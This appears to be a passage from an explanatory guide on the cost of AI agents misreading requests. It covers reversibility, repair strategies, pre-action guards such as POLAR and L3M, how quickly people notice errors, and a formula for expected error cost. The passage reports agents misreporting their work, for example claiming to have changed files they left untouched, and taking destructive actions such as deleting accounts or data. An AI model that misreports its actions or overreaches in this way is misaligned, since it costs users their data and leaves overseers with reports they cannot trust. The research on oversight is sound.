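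Developers can attach hints to tools under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The hints cover whether a tool only reads data, whether it is destructive and whether it deals with outside systems. They don't specify an undo action, who may carry it out or the cost of compensation, so an agent can't tell from them that a booking can be cancelled for a small fee.

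### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

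After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's off-site backups still held the earlier state of the data, but Crane could not restore it himself, and the rental firms had already spent a Saturday working without their records.

An agent can sometimes meet the first condition by saving a copy before it acts. Waghmare and Sufi let this lower an action's class only after the system confirms that the copy exists. The copy also has to include everything the action changes. A saved copy of a private file lets the agent restore the file after an edit, but it doesn't undo a payment that the edit triggered.

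Even when all three conditions are met, a repair can still erase legitimate work done since the mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's later edits every time. Gray had already noticed this problem in transactions that last for days, during which other people change the same records.

Gray's partial solution was to log the change instead of the old value. Suppose a shop has 100 chairs in stock and an agent, misreading a delivery note, adds 20 to the record. A colleague then sells 5, which leaves the record at 115. Restoring the old value of 100 would erase the sale, but subtracting 20 gives the correct count of 95. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. He wrote that nobody knew how far the trick would generalise, and it is hard to see how it could help when two people have rewritten the same sentence.

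### The cost of changing course

Zhai and colleagues are mainly concerned with users who change a request while the agent is working on it. A user who notices halfway through that the agent has misread the request poses the same problem, since some of the finished steps no longer fit. The agent has to go back to an earlier step and continue from there. Zhai and colleagues define the adaptation cost of doing so as:

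adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

Suppose an agent has taken ten steps towards organising a party, at one minute each. In the seventh step, it ordered an indoor dinner from a caterer, but the user now says they wanted a barbecue. Changing the order takes 5 minutes. If the agent goes back to just before the seventh step, it abandons four steps, so the adaptation cost is 5 + 4 = 9 minutes. If it starts from scratch, the adaptation cost is at least 5 + 10 = 15 minutes, and more if any of the first six steps also need compensation.

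Zhai and colleagues prove that the best point to return to is just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the corrected request. They assume that both costs grow the further back the agent goes, and they consider only repairs that return to a single point. If the agent booked a suitable photographer in the ninth step, their procedure cancels that booking along with the dinner, although most people would keep the photographer.

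Adaptation cost is also narrower than error cost. It covers the repair and the wasted steps, but not what other people lose. If the caterer has already bought the fish and nobody pays for it, neither term includes that loss.

#### The Irreversibility Cost Principle

The paper's central claim, the Irreversibility Cost Principle, concerns a finished action that conflicts with the corrected request. If the action changed nothing, there is nothing to undo. If it was reversible, the agent has to perform the inverse action, which typically takes little effort. If it was compensable, the agent has to compensate for it, however skilled the agent is. If it was irreversible, the agent can no longer satisfy the corrected request in full.

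The proof takes only a few lines because each case follows from the definition of its class. The principle is therefore a way of organising cases, and no experiment could confirm or refute it. The definitions also have two problems. The proof relies on compensation having a positive cost "by definition", but the definition of a compensable action doesn't mention cost. The irreversible class also includes actions whose remedy is prohibitively expensive, so some actions in it can be repaired by anyone willing to pay.

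Zhai and colleagues conclude that a more capable model cannot unsend an email, so reducing the cost of repair after an agent has acted requires different tools, such as a booking service that adds a cancellation function.

A further result in the paper is less convincing, because how many tools of each kind an agent has doesn't determine how often it uses them. Zhai and colleagues calculate the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer that at least the remaining share of the agent's actions will carry unavoidable costs. With four tools, one of which sends email, this would mean at least three emails in every twelve steps, but an agent may well read eleven files and send one email.

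#### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues compared ways for an agent to change course mid-task, using StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent plans an event, arranges travel or publishes a report. Each task takes 12 to 15 steps. Partway through, the user changes the request so that it contradicts the agent's first compensable action. The agent ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, and a separate language model scored the result from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over 144 runs for each strategy.

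| Strategy | Quality | Finished steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Return to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

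Returning to the first conflict discarded about a fifteenth as much finished work as starting again, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. But it used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which are usually what the user pays for.

For misreadings, the more relevant comparison is with an agent that knew the final request from the start. That agent did better work in 18 steps than either repair strategy did in about 28 or 30. The gap roughly shows what a clarifying question at the start could save, if the user already knows the answer.

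How much repair helped also depended on the change and the model. When the user only added a requirement, carrying on scored 3.63 and going back scored 3.60, presumably because little of the earlier work was wrong. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, going back beat carrying on by only 0.03 points overall. None of the models is recent, and a stronger one might repair its mistakes better or avoid more of them.

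The researchers assigned each tool its class in advance, and the tools were simulated, so no real caterer had to accept a changed order or guest read a second invitation. The results can therefore be used to compare repair strategies, but not to estimate how often compensation works with real people and companies.

### Looking for an undo before acting

An agent can check whether an action is reversible before taking it. Kang, Cho and colleagues, in *POLAR* (2026), built a guard that searches for a way back before it lets a tool call through. A person first writes down what is known about undoing each tool that changes something. Each entry gets a score between 0 and 1:

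- If another tool exactly reverses the action, the score is the person's confidence in the entry.
- If the reversal works only under some condition, the score is the same while the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If another tool compensates for the action at a loss, the score is the confidence multiplied by the share that is not lost.
- If the action uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

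When the agent proposes a series of calls, POLAR works backwards from the last, looking for an undo step for each. It checks any conditions against the current data. If every call has an undo step, these steps form a recovery plan, which takes the score of its lowest-scoring step. The guard blocks the calls if it can't complete a plan or the score is below 0.8.

Suppose that changing a seat has a score of 0.99, and that cancelling a booking recovers 90% of its value, with full confidence in the entry. The plan for undoing both actions has a score of 0.9, so the guard allows them. If the agent also wants to send a message to an outside company, the score falls to 0 and the guard blocks the calls. POLAR never tests the recovery plan, so an error in the handwritten entries can make an irreversible action look safe.

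Kang and colleagues tested the guard on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six language models. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the larger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. There, the guard most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have wanted.

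The gains may not have come from the search for inverse actions. One variant accepted only exact inverses, and the airline's entries contained none, so it blocked almost every change. With one of the models, it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Preventing a weak model from changing bookings may have been enough to produce the gains. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the guard prevented, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

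*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that assigns each kind of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a website, an "undo ceiling", the most the system could do to reverse it. A tool's ceiling is the lowest ceiling among its effects, so a tool that reads files and runs arbitrary commands counts as irreversible, even though reading changes nothing. A tool's developer may declare a lower ceiling than its effects imply, but if they declare a higher one, the system will not start.

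L3M makes file edits reversible by saving the old contents before each write. For other actions, it makes an exception to the ceiling. An agent can't undo sending code to a remote server, but it may do so without review if a person has specified in advance which servers it may use. L3M labels such tools "tame", as it does tools whose effects it can reverse. Eisenach and colleagues say the rating determines where to direct people's attention and doesn't mean that an action is harmless. A person who has approved a server has approved where data may go, but not everything the agent might send there.

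Both systems rate a combination of effects by the worst one. This makes sense for deciding when to consult a person, because a single permanent effect rules out full restoration. But it is a poor basis for estimating cost. Ten bookings with a 10% cancellation fee get the same POLAR score as one such booking, although cancelling all ten costs ten times as much.

### Reversible does not mean cheap

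Suppose a user tells an agent to "pause the campaign", meaning an advertising campaign, and the agent pauses the online shop it advertises. One click restores the shop as it was. But if the shop normally sells €4,000 of goods an hour, and customers buy elsewhere for the three hours before anyone notices, the owner loses €12,000 in sales. Now suppose the agent misspells a word in an email to a customer. Nobody can take the email back, but the misspelling wastes perhaps a second of the customer's time.

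Both classification schemes rank the email as worse than pausing the shop, which is the wrong order if the classes are read as measures of harm. Under the four-class scheme, the pause is reversible and the email is compensable. Under R0 to R4, the pause is R3 because it affects the availability of a service, while the email is R4, the worst class. Waghmare and Sufi warn against reading their classes this way. They intend them to be used alongside an assessment of severity, and they note that even a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

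Restoration stops a loss from growing, but it doesn't return what people lost while the mistake lasted. The Irreversibility Cost Principle omits that earlier loss because, for a reversible action, it counts only the cost of the inverse, which here is one click.

An irreversible action matters only as much as the thing lost. Deleting the only copy of last year's shopping list is as permanent as deleting the only copy of a thesis, so an agent required to ask before every irreversible action would interrupt the user over many trivial ones. A rule allowing any reversible action would have let the agent close the shop.

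### Choosing before the facts are in

An irreversible choice has an additional cost when useful information is still to come. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about building on natural land in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). Claude Henry made it separately in an article the same year on what he called the "irreversibility effect". A developer can build on a valley next year if it turns out to have little value as wilderness, but can't turn a built-up valley back into wilderness.

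The same reasoning applies to a folder of old video footage. Suppose storing it costs €10 a month. In one month the user will learn whether a client wants a new edit, which has a 30% chance. If the client does, the footage will be worth €60 at the end of the second month, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. There are three possible plans:

- Delete the footage now, which costs and earns nothing.
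- Keep it for both months whatever happens. The expected result is 0.3 × 60 − 20 = −€2.
- Keep it for one month and then decide. The user pays €10, and in 30% of cases pays another €10 to gain €60. The expected result is 0.3 × 50 − 10 = €5.

Keeping the footage for a month and then deciding is €5 better than deleting it today. Someone who compared only the first two plans would delete it, because deleting is €2 better than the second plan. The third plan is €7 better than the second because it lets the user act on the news, which saves them the second month's €10 in 70% of cases. Arrow and Fisher called this kind of benefit quasi-option value, and deleting the footage today gives it up.

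The benefit of delaying deletion disappears if the user will learn nothing in the meantime. It also disappears if the user can restore deleted footage for free, because deleting it then rules nothing out.

An agent that is unsure what a request means can often safely wait. It can ask a question and may have the answer within minutes, and keeping a folder it might have been asked to delete does almost no harm in the meantime. But waiting can also remove an option. If the last seat on a flight is about to sell, an agent that waits for a reply may lose it for good, whereas a booking with a small cancellation fee keeps both options open.

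An estimate should include the benefit of keeping a choice open only once. In the Gmail example, the 5 minutes for wrongly archiving messages already reflects the user's ability to delete them later, so adding a separate amount for that option would make deletion look worse than it is.

When a task has several steps, an agent can often keep its choices open by changing the order of the steps. Gray's rule of holding back real actions achieves this. The agents that cancelled a flight before looking for a window seat on the next one could have looked first. The user would then still have had the original flight when no suitable seat turned up.

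## How soon a wrong result is noticed and undone

An undo only helps if someone uses it while it still works. A Gmail user who first misses a deleted message after its 30 days in the trash is no better off than if there had been no trash. Four things have to happen between a misreading and its repair:

1. The result becomes visible, for example when a confirmation email arrives.
2. Someone looks at it.
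3. Someone who can respond recognises it as wrong.
4. Someone completes the repair.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "Thursday's booking", meaning a restaurant table, and at 9:00 the agent cancels a hotel room instead. The cancellation email arrives at 9:10. The user opens it at noon, assumes it is about the restaurant, and realises the mistake only when the restaurant rings at 15:00 to confirm the table. By 15:30 the user has rebooked the room. The user took six hours to notice the mistake and another half an hour to fix it. A faster notification would have saved ten minutes at most, but an email with the hotel's name in the subject line might have saved three hours by alerting the user at noon.

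The user may not see an agent's results for a while. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, point out that an assistant may use many tools, unseen by the user, before it sends an email. Even visible results go unnoticed until someone looks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Repair can also be slow, because someone first has to find out what went wrong. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people who had 15 minutes to debug a group of agents spent about 10 minutes reading messages before they tried a change.

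### Why a wrong result can look right

A crash or a failed test gives the user a reason to look more closely, but a misreading usually causes neither. Suppose a user asks an agent to "remove inactive users", meaning from a mailing list, but the agent deletes their accounts and truthfully reports that it has removed the inactive users. That report fits both interpretations, so the user can read it carefully and still miss the mistake.

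The record of the agent's actions may not help either. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that an agent typically goes ahead without logging what it didn't know or what it assumed. Someone who checks later will find the deletion, but no sign that the agent chose between two meanings.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that users missed assumptions an agent had made. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two people noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because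 they happened to be watching at the right moment.

An agent's report can also be false. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 descriptions of failures from Reddit. About 10% concerned agents that misreported what they had done. One user later discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. That agent hadn't misread the request, but a false report delays the discovery of a misreading in the same way. People post about failures that annoy or surprise them, so the 10% is not an estimate of how often agents misreport their work.

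Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of failure. Kinds rated as more severe also tended to be rated as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Both ratings are opinions, and nobody measured how long the failures took to discover. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who merely thought it plausible, perhaps partly because nobody can report experiencing a failure they never noticed.

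### Who notices

The user can readily recognise a misreading because they know what they meant. A recipient may see the result sooner but have no reason to think it wrong. A supplier who receives an order for 500 chairs can't tell that the customer wanted 50. Even if the mistake is obvious, such as an invoice addressed to a stranger, the recipient may delete it without replying. Someone who gains from the mistake, such as a Sarah who receives another Sarah's bonus, may prefer to keep quiet. A recipient's discovery therefore ends the time to notice only if they can fix the mistake or they tell someone who can.

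Users never notice some mistakes. Suppose a user asks for "the cheapest flight", and the agent reads this as the cheapest direct flight, which costs €80 more than the one the user would have taken. The error costs €80 even if the user never finds out.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced and who caught each error when a person worked with a team of AI agents. In three experiments, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors. These percentages cover only errors that the person or an agent noticed, so the person's share of all errors may be lower. They also don't show that the person was inattentive, since another agent may have caught an error first. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

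### The chance of noticing in time

Let W be the undo window and m the mean time to notice. The simplest assumption is that an unnoticed mistake is equally likely to come to light in every minute, however long it has already gone unnoticed. The time to notice then follows an exponential distribution, and:

chance of noticing in time = 1 − exp(−W/m)

The term exp(−W/m) is the chance that the mistake is still unnoticed when the window closes. If an email program lets the user cancel a message for 30 seconds and the mean time to notice a mistake is 10 minutes, W/m is 0.05 and the chance of noticing in time is about 5%. If the mean is one minute, W/m is 0.5 and the chance is about 39%. The table gives the chance for other combinations.

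| Undo window | Mean 1 minute | Mean 10 minutes | Mean 1 day | Mean 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 39% | 5% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 1 hour | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If the undo window is as long as the mean time to notice a mistake, only 63% of mistakes are noticed before it closes. For 90% to be noticed in time, the window has to be about 2.3 times the mean, or 23 minutes for a mean of 10 minutes.

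The user also has to finish the repair within the 30-second window. If finding and pressing the undo button takes 10 seconds, the user has only 20 seconds to notice the error, and the 39% falls to 28%.

The estimate needs a separate factor for mistakes that nobody ever notices. Suppose half of all mistakes are never noticed, and the mean time to notice the rest is one minute. The chance of noticing a mistake within 30 seconds is then 0.5 × 39%, or about 20%. A longer window could not raise that chance above 50%.

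#### When the exponential assumption fails

The formula is inaccurate for people who check on a schedule. Suppose an agent files expenses under the wrong heading, each entry can be corrected for 10 days, and the bookkeeper looks only at the end of a 30-day month. The bookkeeper will be in time to correct only the mistakes from the last 10 days, which are a third of the total if mistakes are spread evenly over the month. The mean time to notice is 15 days, for which the formula gives 49%. If entries could be corrected for 30 days, the bookkeeper would be in time for every mistake, but the formula would give 86%. An agent that knows about the month-end check can count the days until then instead of using the formula.

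The formula also fails when a user is sometimes watching and sometimes away. Suppose the user sees a mistake at once in 20% of cases and otherwise comes back after an hour. The mean delay is 48 minutes, so the formula gives a 1% chance of noticing within 30 seconds, but the true chance is 20%. Nights and weekends cause a similar problem, since a mistake late on Friday may go unseen until Monday.

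### Harm that grows and harm that is complete at once

The paused online shop from the discussion of reversibility loses €4,000 an hour until someone restarts it. When harm grows at a steady rate, the expected loss is that rate multiplied by the mean time until the repair is complete. If the owner takes an average of 45 minutes to notice and 15 minutes to restart the shop, the expected loss is €4,000. This calculation uses only the mean, so the time to notice need not follow an exponential distribution. The chance of catching the mistake before an undo window closes also depends on how the times are spread around the mean.

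When an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file, the loss is complete as soon as the command finishes. Finding out quickly may let the user warn a colleague who needs the file, but it doesn't bring the file back. Monitoring after the action therefore helps much less with the file than with the shop. Preventing the loss of the file requires a check before the agent acts, or a delay before the deletion takes effect.

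Some mistakes do no harm at first but a lot later. If an agent enters a meeting on the wrong day, correcting the entry takes a minute at any time before the meeting. The user can still edit the entry afterwards, but by then they have missed the meeting.

### Later steps built on the mistake

Agents usually keep working after a misreading, and later steps may depend on it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how an unverified assumption at the second step of a task can become the basis for everything that follows. Patil and colleagues similarly point out that delayed feedback gives a system time to build further changes on an error.

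Suppose a user asks for a trip to "the Cambridge office", meaning the one in Massachusetts, and the agent books a flight to England. The agent then takes another step every 30 seconds, such as reserving a hotel or inviting a colleague to dinner. Half of these steps depend on the wrong city, and each of those takes 3 minutes to undo. If the user notices the mistake after one minute, there is one such step to undo, which adds 3 minutes to the repair, but after 10 minutes there are ten, which add 30 minutes.

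Neither these minutes nor the count of abandoned steps in StreamBench includes what other people lose, such as the price of a colleague's train ticket to the dinner.

More steps also give people more chances to notice a mistake. A hotel confirmation priced in pounds might alert a user who had skimmed the flight details. This is another reason the chance of noticing may change over time.

### How people supervise Claude Code

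Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how closely people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It reports how long each turn lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

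A user who looks only when the agent stops can't notice a mistake until the turn ends. If the agent makes the mistake at the start of a median turn, the user can't see it for 45 seconds, and a 30-second undo window will have closed by then. In the longest turns, the agent could build on the mistake for three quarters of an hour.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, which rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

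Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges that the cause could also be experienced users setting harder tasks, which need more input, or default settings that push beginners towards approving each action. Approval is weak evidence of attention. The programmer Simon Willison argued on his weblog in August 2026 that people who must click "OK" every few steps become too tired of it for the clicks to keep them safe.

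Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The commonest were:

- The user supplied missing technical context or a correction (32%).
- The agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17%).
- The user had received enough help to continue alone (7%).
- The user wanted to take the next step themselves (7%).
- The user changed the requirements (5%).

Most interruptions over misreadings probably fall under the first reason, but that group also includes cases in which the user simply added information.

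None of these figures measures how many errors users caught. A 9% interruption rate could mean that the agent is reliable and users catch nearly every mistake, or that it is unreliable and they miss most of them. Anthropic's figures for its own staff have the same limitation. Between August and December, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests the agent needed less correction, but it doesn't show what share of the remaining mistakes people found.

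### How many mistakes people catch

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the mistakes are, so Dissanayake and colleagues planted them. In their main experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

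Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

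Most participants who missed a defect had checked the work, but had checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases across the experiment, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

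In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a user's statement that everything looks fine is poor evidence that it is. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but part of that difference may be time spent fixing the code.

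The 39% is an average over defects that participants fixed at rates ranging from 8% to 75%. The average rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so this is weak evidence.

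Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people notice wrong answers. In their second study, 12 technology workers judged finished answers from Magentic-UI, most of them to questions that required searching the web. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the display may not explain the differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

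A third study, with 12 new participants, compared the original display with one built around the checklist. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The improvement came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original display. The new display also made participants more confident when they missed an error (4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.6).

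Detection rates could be lower in everyday use than in these studies, because the participants knew they had to evaluate the agent's work. For misreadings in particular, rates could also be higher, because users can compare the result with what they wanted, whereas participants had to compare it with a task someone else had written. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) more generally criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial verification tasks.

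Even so, an estimate that assumes users eventually notice every mistake is probably too optimistic. If people recognised 39% of misreadings and took an average of one minute to notice those, a 30-second window would let them stop about 16% of all misreadings. A window a hundred times longer would raise this to 39%, the maximum for a window of any length.

### Checking results after the agent has acted

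Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people should often judge what an agent has done instead of approving what it is about to do. They call this "post-facto validation". They reason that code is hard to understand before it runs, while its result may be easy to judge, just as tasting a cake may be more useful than checking the recipe. They accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

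Their system, GoEx, offers two ways to undo a change to a database:

- It can hold the transaction open until the user either confirms the change or cancels it. The user then has as long as they need to notice a mistake, but other people may have to wait before they can work on the same data.
- It can make the change at once and rely on a reverse command, which a language model writes and the system can test on a small model of the database. Others can carry on working, but the reverse command may have unexpected effects.

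GoEx can undo changes to files using Git, a program that keeps earlier versions. When an action can't be reliably undone, as with an email sent some time ago, GoEx uses "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent's permissions. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it.

Patil and colleagues describe a design but did not test how often people notice wrong results. In the later user studies, many participants saw the finished result and accepted it even though it was wrong, which suggests that relying on people to notice errors is a weak point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise the agent while it works. Supervision takes up time the user hoped to save, and the Claude Code data suggest that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience.

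Checking the result afterwards can reveal a misreading that the user missed when approving the command. A user might approve "remove inactive users" without a second thought, but then see that 300 accounts have gone. The benefit depends partly on what happens if the user never looks. If a held change lapses unless the user confirms it, an overlooked mistake leaves the data as it was, although an unconfirmed correct change is also lost. If the change becomes permanent unless the user objects, the mistake goes through. Neither rule protects a user who looks at the wrong result and confirms it.

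## Combining the components into one estimate

After a misreading, either someone undoes the action in time or nobody does. Some costs arise in both cases, and others depend on which of the two happens. If D is the error cost of one particular misreading, then:

D = w + h + q × u + (1 − q) × r

- w is the wasted work: what the agent and the user spent on the wrong action.
- h is the expected harm before someone stops the error or it becomes too late to undo it.
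- q is the chance that someone notices the error in time and successfully undoes it.
- u is the cost of undoing it.
- r is the residual loss, which remains if nobody undoes it.

The undo-window calculation gives only the chance that a user notices a mistake in time, so an estimate of q also has to allow for undos that fail. If users notice 39% of mistakes in time and the undo works nine times out of ten, q is 0.39 × 0.9, or about 0.35. The time spent on a failed undo counts toward r.

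Compensation lowers r. Suppose an email with a wrong price costs a business $400 in goodwill, and a phone call that takes $30 of someone's time restores half of that goodwill. The residual loss is then $200 + $30 = $230.

The formula is equivalent to D = w + h + r − q × (r − u), where r − u, the residual loss minus the cost of undoing, is what a successful undo saves. If undoing a $50 loss would take $80 of the user's time, the user is better off leaving the mistake alone, and an estimate that assumes they will undo it is too high.

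### Where stakes and blast radius enter

Stakes and blast radius mainly affect h and r, and r equals stakes times blast radius if the losses are equal and independent. Suppose sending the wrong price to one client does $20 of harm before anyone notices and leaves a residual loss of $400. If the agent sends it to 50 clients instead, h rises from $20 to $1,000 and r from $400 to $20,000.

The other terms don't necessarily grow in proportion. The agent wrote one email either way, so w stays the same. The cost of undoing depends on the tool, since one command might recall all 50 copies or someone might have to deal with each separately. The chance of noticing in time may rise, because any of the 50 clients could question the price.

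### Adding up the possible misreadings

A request can have several wrong readings, each with its own D, so:

expected error cost = p₁ × D₁ + p₂ × D₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first misreading, p₂ that of the second, and so on.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent has a 9% chance of paying a different invoice from the same supplier, with a D of $150, and a 1% chance of paying a different company, with a D of $9,100. The expected error cost is 13.50 + 91 = $104.50. The less likely misreading contributes 87% of this, so an agent that considered only the most likely mistake would miss most of the cost.

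### Four examples

The table applies the formula to four kinds of action, assuming a 10% chance of one misreading in each case. The code is on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version until someone merges it. All the values are invented, and the reasons for them belong in the discussion of each kind of action.

| Action | w | h | q | u | r | D | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
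| Write a draft | $5 | $0 | 0.95 | $1 | $50 | $8.45 | $0.85 |
| Change code on a branch | $40 | $5 | 0.90 | $10 | $500 | $104.00 | $10.40 |
| Send a client a message | $5 | $20 | 0.05 | $2 | $400 | $405.10 | $40.51 |
| Make a payment | $10 | $10 | 0.50 | $50 | $2,000 | $1,045.00 | $104.50 |

For the payment, the calculation is 10 + 10 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 2,000 = $1,045, and a tenth of that gives an expected cost of $104.50. This is over 120 times the expected cost of the draft, although the agent is equally likely to misread either request.

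The message has a smaller residual loss than the code ($400 compared with $500) and wastes much less work, but its expected cost is almost four times as high because someone usually catches the mistake in the code in time but rarely catches the one in the message.

### Which inputs matter most

In the draft example, wasted work makes up 59% of D. In the message and payment examples, about 95% of D is residual loss, so estimating the wasted work carefully would make almost no difference. Halving r would lower the payment's expected cost from $104.50 to $54.50, but the draft's only from $0.85 to $0.72.

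The next table shows the expected cost if nobody ever undoes the error (q = 0) and if someone always does (q = 1), with everything else unchanged.

| Action | Never undone | As in the example | Always undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | $5.50 | $0.85 | $0.60 |
| Code on a branch | $54.50 | $10.40 | $5.50 |
| Client message | $42.50 | $40.51 | $2.70 |
| Payment | $202.00 | $104.50 | $7.00 |

The code costs more than the message in both outer columns and less in the middle one. Its low cost in the example depends on someone catching nine mistakes out of ten. If q fell below about 0.29, the code would cost more than the message.

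The order of the payment and the message by expected cost can also reverse. If the user could cancel the payment until the next morning, and this raised q from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected cost of the payment would fall to $26.50, below the message's $40.51. The two expected costs are equal when q for the payment is about 0.83.

A small error in q changes D by the largest percentage when q is high. If the true q for the code is 0.8 instead of 0.9, twice as many mistakes get through and D rises by 47%, from $104 to $153. If the true q for the message is 0.1 instead of 0.05, D falls by only 5%. So the estimate for a supposedly safe action depends heavily on how often people actually catch its mistakes.

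Changing r can also reverse the order. A message with a residual loss of $20 has an expected cost of $4.41, less than the code's. If a bad code change that got through cost $10,000, the code's expected cost would be $105.40, slightly more than the payment's.

The probability of a misreading multiplies all the other components. All four examples use 10%, but an agent might misread payment requests less often because they usually name a person and an amount. At 3%, the payment's expected cost would be $31.35, again less than the message's.

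### Acting on an uncertain goal

In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* compared the consequences of right and wrong guesses about a user in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to make calendar appointments. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 example messages, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something.

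Horvitz distinguished four outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either has the goal or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utilities are:

- acting: p × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when they don't)
- not acting: p × (utility of not acting when the user wants action) + (1 − p) × (utility of not acting when they don't)

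The program should act when acting has the higher expected utility, which happens above a threshold probability, p*. In terms of costs:

p* = cost of unwanted action ÷ (cost of unwanted action + cost of failing to act when the user wants it)

Suppose failing to act costs $50. With the D values from the examples, an agent should write the draft if it is more than about 14% sure that the user wants it, but make the payment only if it is more than about 95% sure.

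The threshold also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers it. He also adds dialogue as an option with its own utilities, so an agent can weigh the expected loss from an error against the burden of asking.

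Several of Horvitz's design principles reduce D instead of making the guess more accurate. One is to do less, but correctly, when the goal is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose the day. Guessing the day could have saved more effort, but the user would have had to correct a wrong guess.

Horvitz applied existing decision theory to software that guesses what its user wants. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already worked out how to value information before a decision. LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves or choose the thresholds directly, but each outcome had a single utility. The formula for D splits one of those utilities, the cost of acting wrongly, into parts that an agent can estimate separately.

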